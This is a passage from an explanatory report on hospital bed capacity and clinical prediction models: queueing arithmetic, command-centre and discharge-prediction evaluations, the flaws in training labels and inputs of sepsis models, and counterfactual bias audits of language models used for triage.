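Someone who needs intensive care often cannot wait for it, so when the unit is full she goes to a ward or another hospital. The Danish engineer Agner Erlang worked out the mathematics of this more than a century ago for telephone exchanges, where callers who found every line busy had to hang up. His loss formula gives the share of patients whom a unit with *c* beds turns away:

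share turned away = (*a*ᶜ ÷ *c*!) ÷ (1 + *a* + *a*² ÷ 2! + … + *a*ᶜ ÷ *c*!)

Here *c*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *c*, and *a* is the number of arrivals per day multiplied by the average stay in days. By Little's law, *a* is the average number of beds patients would fill if the unit never turned anyone away. For a unit with two arrivals a day and an average stay of four days, *a* is 8.

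| | Share turned away | Patients turned away per year | Average beds in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten beds, four-day stays | 12.2% | 89 | 7.0 |
| Ten beds, stays 5% shorter | 10.4% | 76 | 6.8 |
| Eleven beds, four-day stays | 8.1% | 59 | 7.3 |

The ten-bed unit turns away almost one patient in eight, even though three of its beds are empty on average. Patients arrive in clusters, so the unit is sometimes half empty and sometimes full. Average occupancy is therefore a poor measure of how often patients go without a bed, and it hardly changes when the unit improves.

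Shortening stays by 5%, or just under five hours each, lets the unit admit 13 more patients a year. An extra bed lets it admit about 30 more, though that bed needs nurses day and night. The unit would have to shorten stays by about 12%, or 11 hours, to match the extra bed. The discharge-readiness model described earlier could save a median of five to nine hours at best, so it would add less capacity than one extra bed.

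The formula rests on several assumptions:

- Patients arrive independently of one another, at the same average rate day and night.
- Any free bed suits any patient.
- Patients stay no longer or shorter when the unit is full.
- Anyone who finds the unit full goes elsewhere and does not come back.

The formula's result depends only on the average length of stay, however much individual stays vary. Real units violate most of the other assumptions. Surgeons schedule some of the arrivals, doctors at Kaiser moved surgical patients out sooner when intensive care was crowded, and a patient who goes to a ward may get worse and need the unit after all. The formula is better for comparing options than for predicting how many patients a particular hospital will turn away.

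Sharing beds can help more than either change in the table. If two of these units pooled their 20 beds, they would turn away 6.4% of patients instead of 12.2%, without adding beds or shortening stays, because one unit would often be quiet when the other was busy. Pooling doesn't require a forecast, but it does require staff who can see the status of every bed and have the authority to assign patients to it.

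### Bradford's command centre

A hospital command centre puts the people who manage beds, transfers and discharges in one room with live information about the whole hospital. Bradford Royal Infirmary, an 800-bed hospital in northern England, opened one in November 2019. Up to 30 staff face a wall of eight large screens, which show spare capacity, the state of the emergency department, unfinished discharge tasks and patients who may be getting worse. In its announcement, *Bradford Teaching Hospitals Set to Transform Care with Command Centre* (2019), the supplier, GE HealthCare, promised shorter waits with the help of "advanced analytics and machine learning".

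England's National Institute for Health and Care Research funded the evaluation with public money. Most of the researchers worked at universities, though some belonged to the Bradford hospital's own research institute. The full report, *Implementing an artificial intelligence command centre in the NHS* (Johnson, McCrorie and colleagues, 2024), describes the software as using rule-based algorithms. The study therefore tested better information and closer teamwork more than prediction.

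*The impact of hospital command centre on patient flow and data quality* (Mebrahtu, McInerney and colleagues, 2023) analysed 203,807 emergency admissions and 197,084 A&E visits between January 2018 and August 2021 to measure the effect on waits. It used an interrupted time series, which extends the trend from before a change and compares later results with it. After the command centre went live, the average stay of emergency inpatients was 1.7 hours shorter than expected (95% confidence interval 10.3 hours shorter to 6.9 hours longer). Neither this difference nor the change in time from arrival in A&E to treatment was statistically significant.

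The centre may still have had an effect. Before the pandemic, the average stay was mostly between 70 and 90 hours. Cutting an 80-hour stay by five hours would free about one bed in 16, a useful gain that the study could easily have missed. COVID-19 also reached the hospital within months of the launch and disrupted everything the researchers were measuring.

*Effect of a hospital command centre on patient safety* (Mebrahtu, McInerney and colleagues, 2023) compared Bradford with a nearby hospital trust that started without a command centre. It estimated that the death rate among emergency admissions fell by 1.3 percentage points in both places once Bradford's centre was live. Without the comparison, Bradford's fall might have been credited to the centre. The size of these estimates is also doubtful, because the estimated fall in Bradford in the final phase was 2.5 points, although the death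 rate had been only 1.5% at the start. The researchers had just six months of data from before the changes, a short period from which to extend a trend.

Readmissions within 72 hours looked better in Bradford than at the other trust, but Bradford's rate had already fallen from 8.2% to 6.8% during a general programme to improve patient flow, before any screens were in use. The comparison also became less reliable over time because staff from the other trust visited Bradford and copied parts of the centre.

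Bradford's staff told Johnson and colleagues that the centre had helped them manage the hospital through the pandemic, but they credited the way they had adapted their work rather than the technology itself. Some front-line staff felt watched. The central team often had to phone wards because the records were out of date, which made the shared view of the beds much less useful.

Other hospitals report larger benefits. Johns Hopkins, for example, reported that its command centre cut the time to assign a bed to an emergency patient by 3.5 hours, but Mebrahtu and colleagues point out that such reports do not come from systematic studies.

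### Predicting who will go home

Patients often stay in hospital after they have recovered because they are waiting for medicines, transport, a last test or a place in a nursing home. If staff know two days ahead that a patient will probably leave, they can start arranging these during treatment, which can shorten the wait afterwards. Taking blood on arrival saves time in the same way, because the lab can run the tests while the patient waits to see a doctor.

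Hartford HealthCare, a network of seven hospitals in Connecticut, has reported the largest effect. Each morning, its models predict whether a patient will leave within 24 or 48 hours, move to intensive care or die in hospital, and where the patient will go after discharge. Staff use these predictions, shown with colour-coded alerts, in their daily review of patients.

*Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (2023) used a difference-in-differences design to compare changes in length of stay between 15 units that were using the tool and 12 that had not yet started. By this measure, the tool shortened stays by 0.67 days. The later journal version, *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at Hartford HealthCare*, puts the reduction at 0.63 days and reports that doctors began the discharge paperwork earlier, which is how one would expect such a tool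 to shorten stays.

By Little's law, a hospital that admits 40 patients a day would need 25 fewer beds, about a whole ward, if stays fell by 0.63 days. In the units without the tool, the average stay rose by 0.89 days, from 4.96 to 5.85. If the first estimate is the difference between the two groups' changes, stays also rose in the units with the tool, by about 0.2 days. The benefit would then be an avoided increase, and the estimate would depend on whether stays in the 15 units with the tool would otherwise have risen as much as in the 12 without it. They might not have, especially if the better-organised units adopted the tool first.

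Academics, a consultancy and Hartford's own staff did the work. The network had a commercial interest in the results. Hartford Business Journal reports that the network joined the MIT mathematician Dimitris Bertsimas in launching a company to reduce hospital stays through data analytics. The savings of $52 million to $67 million a year in the journal version of the paper are projected and would depend on the network closing the freed beds or filling them profitably.

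Results from Johns Hopkins are mixed. *Machine-learning-based hospital discharge predictions* (Levin, Barnes and colleagues, 2020) describes a project that displayed same-day and next-day discharge predictions on four units, where doctors, nurses and others meet to plan each patient's departure. Stays fell by more than 12 hours on one medical unit and on a unit for patients with heart monitors, but didn't change on the surgical unit or the other medical unit. The researchers attribute some of the difference to how well each unit put the project into practice. That is plausible, but the study had no simultaneous control group, so other changes on the two units where stays fell could also explain the difference. The team included Levin and Hinson, the developers of TriageGO.

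Stronger evidence comes from a randomised trial at four American hospitals during the pandemic. The researchers displayed a risk score for some COVID-19 patients and not for others, hoping that doctors would send low-risk patients home sooner. They detected no difference in length of stay. As in the heart-ward trial of CoMET, staff did not have to act on the score. Doctors may also have been especially cautious with a new disease. The result does not rule out a benefit from a tool that staff use to start discharge tasks.

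Staff can use a discharge prediction regularly and still doubt it. *Assessing an Artificial Intelligence Assisted Discharge Prediction Tool* describes 170 patients whom a model expected to leave within 48 hours. Case managers used the tool for 95.9% of them, but clinicians who commented on the prediction agreed with it only 53% of the time. True agreement may be higher, since people are more likely to comment when they disagree. A prediction that a patient will leave doesn't help if the team thinks she is too ill to go, or if she is ready but no nursing home will take her.

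Discharge predictions can also help a hospital plan, even if they don't shorten any stays. *Predicting individual patient and hospital-level discharge using machine learning* (Wei, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested models on a year of stored records from Oxfordshire. Adding up the individual probabilities gave daily discharge totals that were wrong by an average of 4.9% for emergency patients and 8.9% for planned admissions. If 100 emergency patients leave on a typical day, the error is about five beds. With these totals and a forecast of admissions like the one in London, a manager could estimate in the morning whether the hospital will run out of beds by evening. The models were less accurate for patients who had already been in hospital a long time, who account for a large share of occupied beds.

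### Acting on a crowding forecast six hours ahead

Many hospitals have a full capacity protocol, a plan for adding beds and staff when the emergency department becomes too crowded. Managers usually start it once crowding is bad, and the extra help takes hours to arrive. *Do Machine Learning-Guided Proactive Full Capacity Protocols Mitigate Emergency Department Overcrowding?* (Aram, Vural and colleagues, 2026) used a computer simulation to test whether using a forecast to start the protocol sooner could help.

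The simulation was of a large American emergency department with 75 treatment rooms and about 184 arrivals a day. A model predicted the number of people in the waiting room six hours ahead, with an average error of 2.5 patients. When the protocol started, the department stopped accepting transfers from other hospitals and, after a three-hour delay, gained ten hallway beds and five temporary nurses. Five nurses would add between a sixth and a fifth to the number treating patients. The simulation assumed that these nurses were always available and that everyone followed the plan fully and immediately.

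Aram and colleagues simulated ten years of starting the protocol early and ten years of starting it once the waiting room had become crowded. With the middle of three crowding thresholds, starting early reduced the time spent above the threshold by about 5%. With the most sensitive threshold, the reduction was about 21%. The average stay fell by about 4 minutes and the average wait by about 1 minute with the middle threshold, but chance could explain both. By Little's law, shortening the average stay by 4 minutes would mean half a patient fewer in a department that holds about 42.

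With early starts, the hospital also used its extra staff more often, though each use of the protocol was about two hours shorter. The paper describes the increase as "around 10 times more" in one place and "slightly more often" in another. If early starts added ten uses a year, the cost might be about the same. If they multiplied the number of uses by ten, the hospital would need its temporary nurses far more of the time, and some of the benefit would come from extra staffing rather than better timing.

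Three details of the design make machine learning's contribution uncertain. The protocol could also start early without a forecast, if the waiting room had been filling for four hours and more than 80% of the treatment rooms were in use. A hospital could apply that rule by hand, and the main comparison doesn't separate its effect from the model's. The researchers also trained the model on waiting-room numbers from their own simulation, which are probably easier to predict than those of a real department. Even on the simulated numbers, linear regression was almost as accurate as the model, with an average error of 2.6 patients.

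Another problem is that the threshold for crowding rises after a busy period. It is the average number of people waiting over the past 48 hours plus one, two or three standard deviations (a measure of how much the number varies). If 20 people have been waiting on average and the standard deviation is 5, the middle threshold is 30. After two days with an average of 40 waiting and the same standard deviation, it would be 50, and a room with 45 people would not count as crowded by that threshold. A hospital that adopted this system would also need a fixed upper limit.

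The team plans a live pilot at the hospital whose records it used. The pilot's most important test may be whether managers can find five nurses at three hours' notice.

### When a delay moves to the next stage

Speeding up one stage of care helps only if the next stage can keep pace. Suppose a new tool shortens triage by ten minutes, but the department's only scanner already has a constant queue. Patients who need a scan join the queue ten minutes sooner and wait in it ten minutes longer, so they go home no earlier, even though triage times have improved.

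The A&E records from Bradford show a similar pattern. Mebrahtu and colleagues measured how the average time for each stage changed in the period after the command centre went live:

| Stage | Change in minutes |
|---|---|
| Arrival to assessment | −9.7 |
| Assessment to treatment | −21.0 |
| Treatment to end of consultation | +53.4 |
| End of consultation to leaving A&E | +0.9 |

Measured over the first two stages alone, patients were getting treatment half an hour sooner, but the changes across all four stages add up to a visit about 24 minutes longer.

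The pandemic could account for much of this, and gaps in the records make the total unreliable. Over the whole study, staff recorded no treatment time for 43% of visits, and the gaps grew when the centre opened, so the averages for different stages describe different groups of patients. If staff had begun to record the start of treatment earlier, one stage would look shorter and the next longer with no change in care. In a second analysis, which counted only the technology as the intervention, the stage times improved. The figures illustrate how a delay can move from one stage to another, but they are weak evidence that the command centre caused the shift.

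To find out whether a delay has moved, a hospital has to follow the same patients past the stage that it tried to improve:

| What improves | Where the problem can reappear | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first assessment | Waits for tests, treatment or a decision | Total time from arrival to leaving the department |
| Boarding in the emergency department | Patients waiting in a ward corridor or a holding area | Time from the decision to admit to arrival in a staffed ward bed |
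| Length of stay in intensive care | Sicker patients on the wards | Deaths and returns to intensive care within seven days |
| Length of stay in hospital | Readmissions, or longer stays in nursing homes | Total days in any bed over the next month |
| Emergency department crowding | Ambulances queuing outside, or refused transfers | Ambulance handover times and the number of patients refused |

Averages also leave out people who never reach the stage being measured. If more patients give up and go home, the average wait of those who stay can fall. If an intensive-care unit turns away more patients, the results for those it admits may look no worse. To measure what a prediction has achieved, a hospital therefore has to count everyone who came or asked for a bed, including those who left or were turned away.

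## How noisy records and flawed training labels misplace patients

A hospital with free beds and staff ready to act on a prediction may still send help to the wrong patients, because models learn who is ill from past records, which are often incomplete and sometimes preserve earlier mistakes.

### Labels that record a shortage of beds

Many of the models described so far treat admission to intensive care as a sign of serious illness. TriageGO's critical-care risk includes it, and so do most deterioration scores. But the decision to admit depends partly on whether a bed is free. At Kaiser Permanente, about 10.5% of emergency patients went straight to intensive care when the unit had room and 4.2% when it was busy. If a patient needed intensive care but the unit was full, and they survived on a ward, the training data labels them as not having needed it.

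Bed shortages distort a model's ranking of patients when some kinds of patient arrive to a full unit more often than others. If shortages affected everyone equally, the model would underestimate all the risks but still rank patients correctly. Suppose patients with pneumonia and patients with drug overdoses need intensive care equally often. Half the pneumonia patients arrive when the unit is busy, because many of them come in winter, but only one in 20 overdose patients does. At Kaiser's admission rates, 7.4% of the pneumonia patients and 10.2% of the overdose patients would go to intensive care. A model trained on these records would rank the overdose patients higher, even in summer when there are beds for both.

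Developers could reduce this error by adding the unit's occupancy to the training data and having the model predict each new patient's risk as if the unit had room. This works only if similar patients arrived at busy and quiet times, and if doctors used the beds well when the unit was quiet. Training on deaths instead would make the label less dependent on bed availability, but it would miss patients whom treatment saved, like the one with low blood sugar described earlier.

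### Outcomes that the hospital never sees

A hospital may never learn that an emergency patient it sent home died there. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because an outcome is visible only for patients whom someone chose to test or admit. In a hypothetical example, two groups have identical triage records and the same 6% true risk of death, but doctors admit half of group A and a quarter of group B.

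| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 200 | 200 |
| Admitted | 100 | 50 |
| Deaths in hospital, which the records show | 10 | 7 |
| Deaths at home, which they don't | 2 | 5 |
| True risk | 6% | 6% |
| Risk calculated from admitted patients only | 10% | 14% |
| Risk if everyone sent home counts as a survivor | 5% | 3.5% |

Both of the obvious calculations are wrong. The first makes group B look sicker than group A, while the second makes it look healthier. A model trained the second way would move group B's members down the list because doctors had admitted fewer of them in the past.

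Sadhuka, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring*, tried to correct for this by treating the doctor's decision as evidence. Their model assumes that a doctor estimates the patient's risk of dying, *p*, partly from recorded facts and partly from things nobody wrote down, such as slurred speech. The doctor then compares *p* with two thresholds:

- **Home** if *p* is below the hospital threshold.
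- **Ward** if *p* is between the hospital threshold and the intensive-care threshold.
- **Intensive care** if *p* is at or above the intensive-care threshold.

The method estimates the thresholds, the weight of each recorded fact and the influence of unrecorded facts together by finding the values that best explain both the decisions and the deaths. On simulated patients, whose outcomes the researchers knew, it predicted the hidden deaths with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.74 for the best simpler model.

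They then applied it to 425,087 emergency visits to Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston between 2008 and 2019. It ranked patients hardly better than an ordinary logistic regression (an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.67, averaged over deaths and intensive-care admissions), but its predicted probabilities were much better calibrated. Nobody could check the estimates it was designed to improve, those for patients who went home.

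The model estimated that women had to reach a 5.1% risk of death before doctors sent them to intensive care, compared with 4.5% for men. The estimated thresholds for hospital admission were 0.43% for women and 0.32% for men. The raw figures are consistent with these estimates. A smaller share of women than men went to intensive care (5.7% against 8.0%), but the death rate there was slightly higher for women (13.1% against 12.4%).

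Sadhuka and colleagues call the gap small and can't explain it. It may reflect bias, or more women may have arrived when intensive care was nearly full, but the records contain no occupancy data to test the second explanation. The model also assumes that doctors allocate beds by risk of death, though a good doctor would also consider how much intensive care would help the patient. Linking hospital records to death registers would reveal deaths at home, but not missed illnesses that patients survived.

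### The first Epic Sepsis Model

These problems matter a great deal in sepsis detection, because hundreds of American hospitals have used the same flawed model. Epic, the record-system company that made the deterioration index described earlier, released its first sepsis model in 2018. The model is a logistic regression that scores each patient from 0 to 100 several times an hour.

The training label for Epic's sepsis model had two faults, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic counted patients as septic if the hospital had billed for sepsis, although billing habits vary between hospitals and departments. It also set the start of sepsis as the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, and patients whose sepsis they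 missed were labelled as not having it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Michigan researchers tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, defining sepsis mainly by test results and vital signs. They found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported.

| At an alert threshold of 6 | Patients |
|---|---|
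| Stays with sepsis | 2,552 |
| Stays with an alert | 6,971 (18% of all stays) |
| Sepsis cases with an alert | 843 (sensitivity 33%) |
| Sepsis cases without an alert | 1,709 |
| False alarms | 6,128 (PPV 12%) |

The model correctly flagged 843 patients, but 660 of them received timely antibiotics anyway. An alert might have helped the other 183, or about one in every 38 patients flagged, including false alarms.

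*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, by Jercich, quotes Epic's reply, which emphasised the same 183 patients. The company argued that the model is meant to find cases that staff might otherwise miss. It also said that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and that a higher one would suit ward doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms, but the model would then miss more than the 67% of cases it already missed, and its poor AUROC would not improve.

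### Alerts that arrive after the doctor has acted

Suppose a doctor suspects at 2 pm that the 72-year-old woman with pneumonia is becoming septic, and orders a blood culture and a lactate test. The orders enter her record and raise her score, which triggers an alert at 2:20. If she meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 3 pm, the alert counts as a correct prediction made 40 minutes early, even though her doctor suspected sepsis before the alert. This is called label leakage, because information about the answer gets into the model's inputs. It can inflate the model's measured accuracy and also misallocate staff. A nurse who responds to the alert is not available to a patient whose infection nobody suspects, and whose score is low because nobody has ordered tests.

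Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect on 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital. In 85% of sepsis cases, the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. They then recalculated the model's accuracy using progressively earlier predictions.

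| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first of those orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

By the last measure, the model was no better than chance at finding patients before their doctors did. The team's explanation is that some of the model's inputs probably reflect clinicians' own suspicions (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024).

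Leakage explains only part of the drop. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, age and past visits but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Earlier predictions are harder for any model. The comparison may also be unfair to both models because it uses each patient's highest score. Someone treated two hours after arrival has had few chances to reach a high score, while someone who stays four days without sepsis has had hundreds.

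Staff behaviour can be a useful input. CONCERN uses it deliberately, to show doctors when nurses are worried. But a sepsis alert based on a doctor's own orders gives that doctor no new information.

A late alert may still help sometimes. In almost half of the sepsis cases, the first order was a lactate test, and an alert at that point could still remind the doctor to give antibiotics. Epic (2021) cites an independent study in which its warning system led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. The company made a similar point in reply to the 2024 findings, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. But Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which patients got antibiotics no sooner. The benefit probably depends largely on whether staff read the alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October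 2026, reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of these alerts in 2023.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022 and changed its definition of sepsis to match the international consensus, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022) reports. The new model uses boosted decision trees, like the New York admission model, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Three large evaluations appeared in 2026:

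- Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied live use at four health systems.
- Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the model at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, without showing staff the scores.
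- Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, did the same at three hospitals in the Boston area, using Epic's standard version without retraining.

| | Wong and colleagues | Dutta and colleagues | Tuttle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 227,091 | 198,494 | 31,951 |
| AUROC | 0.82–0.92 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
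| Sensitivity at the threshold used | 60% | 82% | 62% |
| PPV at that threshold | 13–26% | 11% | 14.5% |

The new version is clearly better. When Wong and colleagues ran the old one silently on the same patients, its PPV at the same sensitivity was only 7 to 14%. Leakage also seems to be a much smaller problem. When they used only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell by no more than 0.03. The median correct alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the hospital system.

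Live alerts could have inflated these results. The new definition counts a patient as infected only if a clinician orders a culture and gives antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a clinician to do both. But the share of patients with sepsis didn't change after the launch, which suggests this effect was small. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. In their data, accuracy held up when they excluded predictions made after cultures and antibiotics, but the AUROC fell to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order.

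The high AUROC again comes largely from easy comparisons. In about two-thirds of the visits at Mass General Brigham, the patient went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of these patients had sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the department. The lower figure is the relevant one for a doctor deciding which admitted patient needs closer monitoring.

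Tuttle and colleagues also tested, at each hour of a stay, whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, and false alerts rose to 24 for every true one, from six when they counted each stay once. The other two studies reported AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for individual predictions over four to twelve hours. Local retraining may explain some of the difference. So may the hour-by-hour method, which compares patients only with others at the same point in their stay, so the model's AUROC doesn't benefit from most sepsis starting early.

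Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for several hours to spare staff, a practice Wong and colleagues recommend. Tuttle and colleagues found that an eight-hour mute cut the AUROC to 0.53, close to chance. If a patient sets off a false alarm at noon and becomes septic at 6 pm, the mute blocks the alert she needs. A mute that ended early if the score rose sharply might avoid this, though neither study tested one.

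More than 100 health-care organisations were still using the old model in August 2025, so its faults still matter. At that time, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals had the new one. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a meta-analysis in which the sepsis model's pooled AUROC was 0.65. Epic objected, with some justification, that most of the studies tested its first-generation models.

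### When does sepsis begin?

There is no single test for sepsis, so researchers identify it in records by applying a set of rules. Dutta and colleagues tried three common sets, and the results depended heavily on which one they used.

| Definition | Patients with sepsis | Median time from arrival to onset | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3, the international consensus | 5,832 | 4.1 hours | 0.89 |
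| SEP-1, for hospital quality reports | 2,366 | 5.8 hours | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event, for public-health monitoring | 3,881 | 1.7 hours | 0.85 |

For the typical patient, an alert three hours after arrival would be about an hour early under the first definition, almost three hours early under the second, and more than an hour late under the third.

Even an alert that comes before the official onset may be too late to be useful. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (2025), Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues showed 153 clinicians descriptions of real sepsis cases and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average, the clinicians chose a time 7.0 hours before onset as defined by Sepsis-3. A model that warned four hours before that onset would therefore prompt treatment three hours later than these clinicians wanted.

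The gap is probably smaller on a real ward. All eight cases in the survey were sepsis, so treating early was never a mistake, whereas doctors also see many patients with similar symptoms who don't need antibiotics. Weissman and colleagues propose training models on outcomes that match the decision at the bedside, such as when treatment should start. To create that label, experts would have to review many cases, and they often disagree, as they did in the KATE study.

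### Missing and mistimed measurements

Errors in the inputs can misplace a patient even when the label is sound. The simplest such error is a missing value. At Mass General Brigham, if the record didn't show how a patient was getting oxygen, the sepsis model defaulted to ordinary air. This is usually right, but if nobody has recorded a patient's oxygen mask, she looks healthier than she is. An unrecorded mask would also lower her NEWS score by 2 points. The woman with pneumonia scored 6 on the ward, one point short of an emergency response. If she had needed a mask to reach her oxygen saturation of 93%, her correct score would have been 8, enough to qualify for that response.

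A missing test can also lower a patient's place on the list. Doctors order a lactate test when they are worried about a patient, so a model can learn that patients without one are usually fine. This improves its accuracy on average, but it lowers the priority of a patient whose illness nobody has noticed.

Epic advises hospitals to disregard its new sepsis model's scores during a patient's first hour in hospital if there is no complete blood count yet, because the scores are unreliable without it. Between 10% and 30% of sepsis patients at the four health systems met the criteria before they had a usable score, and Wong and colleagues left them out of the analysis. If those patients counted as missed, the model's sensitivity would be between 42% and 54% instead of 60%. Many of them were probably so ill on arrival that staff didn't need an alert. Still, a hospital with a slow laboratory will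 have more patients without a usable score, and triage staff can't wait for blood results.

Delays between measuring a patient and updating her record cause a different error. Suppose a nurse measures a breathing rate of 28 at 2 am but enters it at 2:50. For those 50 minutes, the software ranks the patient by her previous, slower rate. If the nurse enters 2 am as the measurement time, researchers who later test the model on the stored record will credit it with a warning at 2 am that nobody could have received. Laboratory results cause the same problem when the database lists when the nurse took the blood instead of when the result came back. An old reading can also keep a patient too high on the list if she has improved but nobody has measured her again.

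Running a model silently on live data reveals many of these faults, because the model can use only what staff have entered so far. The Mayo Clinic's admission model lost little accuracy when it moved from stored to live records, but a model that relies on recent test results could lose much more.

### Vague complaints and misleading oxygen readings

Triage nurses often have to choose one main complaint from a menu, even when a patient has several symptoms. In the Boston emergency data, Sadhuka and colleagues estimated that a man's odds of death were 2.2 times as high with a complaint of shortness of breath as with one of back pain. A man with a torn aorta may have both. If the nurse's choice changed nothing else, a 2% risk under "back pain" would become 4.3% under "shortness of breath", enough to cross many thresholds. Entries such as "weakness" or "unwell" are worse, because they cover everything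 from poor sleep to sepsis, and the model can only start from the average risk of everyone with that label. Language models can use the nurse's free text instead, which may help if the nurse has time to write more than a few words.

Some measurements are consistently too high or too low. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in the blood by shining light through a finger, and melanin absorbs some of that light. Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues compared oximeter readings with blood samples in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (2020). When the oximeter showed a normal-looking 92 to 96%, the true value was below 88% in 11.7% of readings from Black patients and 3.6% from white patients.

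An oxygen saturation reading that is too high lowers a patient's priority under almost every triage system. The ESI handbook tells nurses to reconsider the level of an adult whose saturation is below 92%, but a patient at 89% whose oximeter shows 93% would not meet that threshold. On the ward, if the woman with pneumonia had a true saturation of 90% while the oximeter displayed 93%, an accurate reading would raise her NEWS to 7, and staff would call for an emergency response.

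A model trained mostly on lighter-skinned patients keeps the oximeter's bias, because it learns the risk that an oxygen reading of 93% carries for them and applies it to everyone. Adding race as an input could correct part of the error, but skin colour varies widely within racial groups, and the model might also learn other, unwanted differences in past care. Better oximeters would correct the readings themselves. Until hospitals have them, staff can take a blood sample when a patient looks unwell despite a reassuring reading, though they can't do that for everyone at triage.

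### Who gets the wrong triage level

Nurses' mistakes also affect some groups of patients more than others. Black patients at Kaiser were at higher risk of both under-triage and over-triage. At Beth Israel Deaconess, Sadhuka and colleagues found that nurses rated women only 0.03 of a level less urgent than men with the same estimated risk of death. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, also cite studies that found differences by language and insurance. Language can affect triage because a patient who needs an interpreter to describe her chest pain may leave the desk with a shorter, vaguer record.

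A model trained on nurses' triage levels will copy these differences. One trained on outcomes may avoid them, but only if the outcome measures illness equally well in every group. Aljohani and colleagues cite the best-known failure, in which developers of a care-management algorithm used past health spending as a stand-in for illness. Less had been spent on Black patients than on other patients who were just as ill, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower risk scores.

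The recent sepsis studies found little sign of racial disparity, but their labels could hide one. Wong and colleagues found no group for which the new Epic model performed disproportionately badly, and Tuttle and colleagues found sensitivity between 57% and 63% in every racial group. These studies count a patient as septic only if staff suspected an infection and treated it. If staff overlook sepsis more often in one group, the overlooked patients are labeled as not having sepsis, and the audit can't detect that the model missed them too.

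Age made a much larger difference. At the same threshold, the model found 369 of 550 sepsis cases (67%) in patients over 69, with about 2,300 false alarms, but only 19 of 54 (35%) in those under 34, with about 60 false alarms. Lowering the threshold for young adults would probably catch more of their cases without adding many false alarms, since even a fivefold increase would mean only about 240 more. But young adults have so few cases that a hospital would need several years of data to choose that threshold well.

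### Changing one detail of the record

Ordinary records make it hard to tell whether a model treats two groups differently or the groups differ in health. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving a model the same case twice with one detail changed.

Researchers at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas ran one large test of this kind. Alexander reports that they took real records from two American hospitals and paired patients who looked equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later got worse. They asked several language models which patient to see first, then added a detail to the summary of the patient who got worse. They ran 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail.

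Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department did harm in every model and at both hospitals, switching the model's choice to the wrong patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons. Mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Stigmatising descriptions caused 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more harmful switches than neutral descriptions of the same history. Adding the patient's race, language or insurance had no consistent harmful effect.

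These rates would be lower across a whole waiting room, where most pairs of patients are easier to rank. The researchers also designed the test to find harm. They added the detail to the patient who got worse, so any detail that lowered that patient's priority could only make the choice worse. Frequent visitors may be less likely than others to be critically ill on an average visit. If so, a model that gave this some weight would sometimes be right, but the result shows that it could rank frequent visitors too low when they are seriously ill.

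Aljohani and colleagues did a similar test on ten openly available language models, using 352 records of children at triage. They added one phrase about the child's background or circumstances and instructed the models to ignore such information. Qwen2.5-7B, a small general-purpose model, still changed its ESI level in 16% of cases. After the researchers trained it further on about 117,000 triage cases with the levels nurses had assigned, it changed its level in 5.3%. Larger models and models built for medicine were often less stable.

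Before the extra training, adding that a family needed an interpreter moved 17% of children to a more urgent level and 9% to a less urgent one. Adding that the family spoke English moved 5% to a more urgent level and 14% to a less urgent one. Since even mentioning English changed the level for 19% of children, much of the movement came from adding any text at all, and only the difference between the two phrases can be attributed to language.

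After the extra training, the model still chose a more urgent level every time the researchers added that a child was having a seizure. But mentioning a busy night or weekend still moved 10.5% of children to a less urgent level, compared with 6.5% for a weekday, although crowding should not affect the level. The model learned from the levels nurses assigned, so even consistent answers may be biased in ways this kind of test can't detect.

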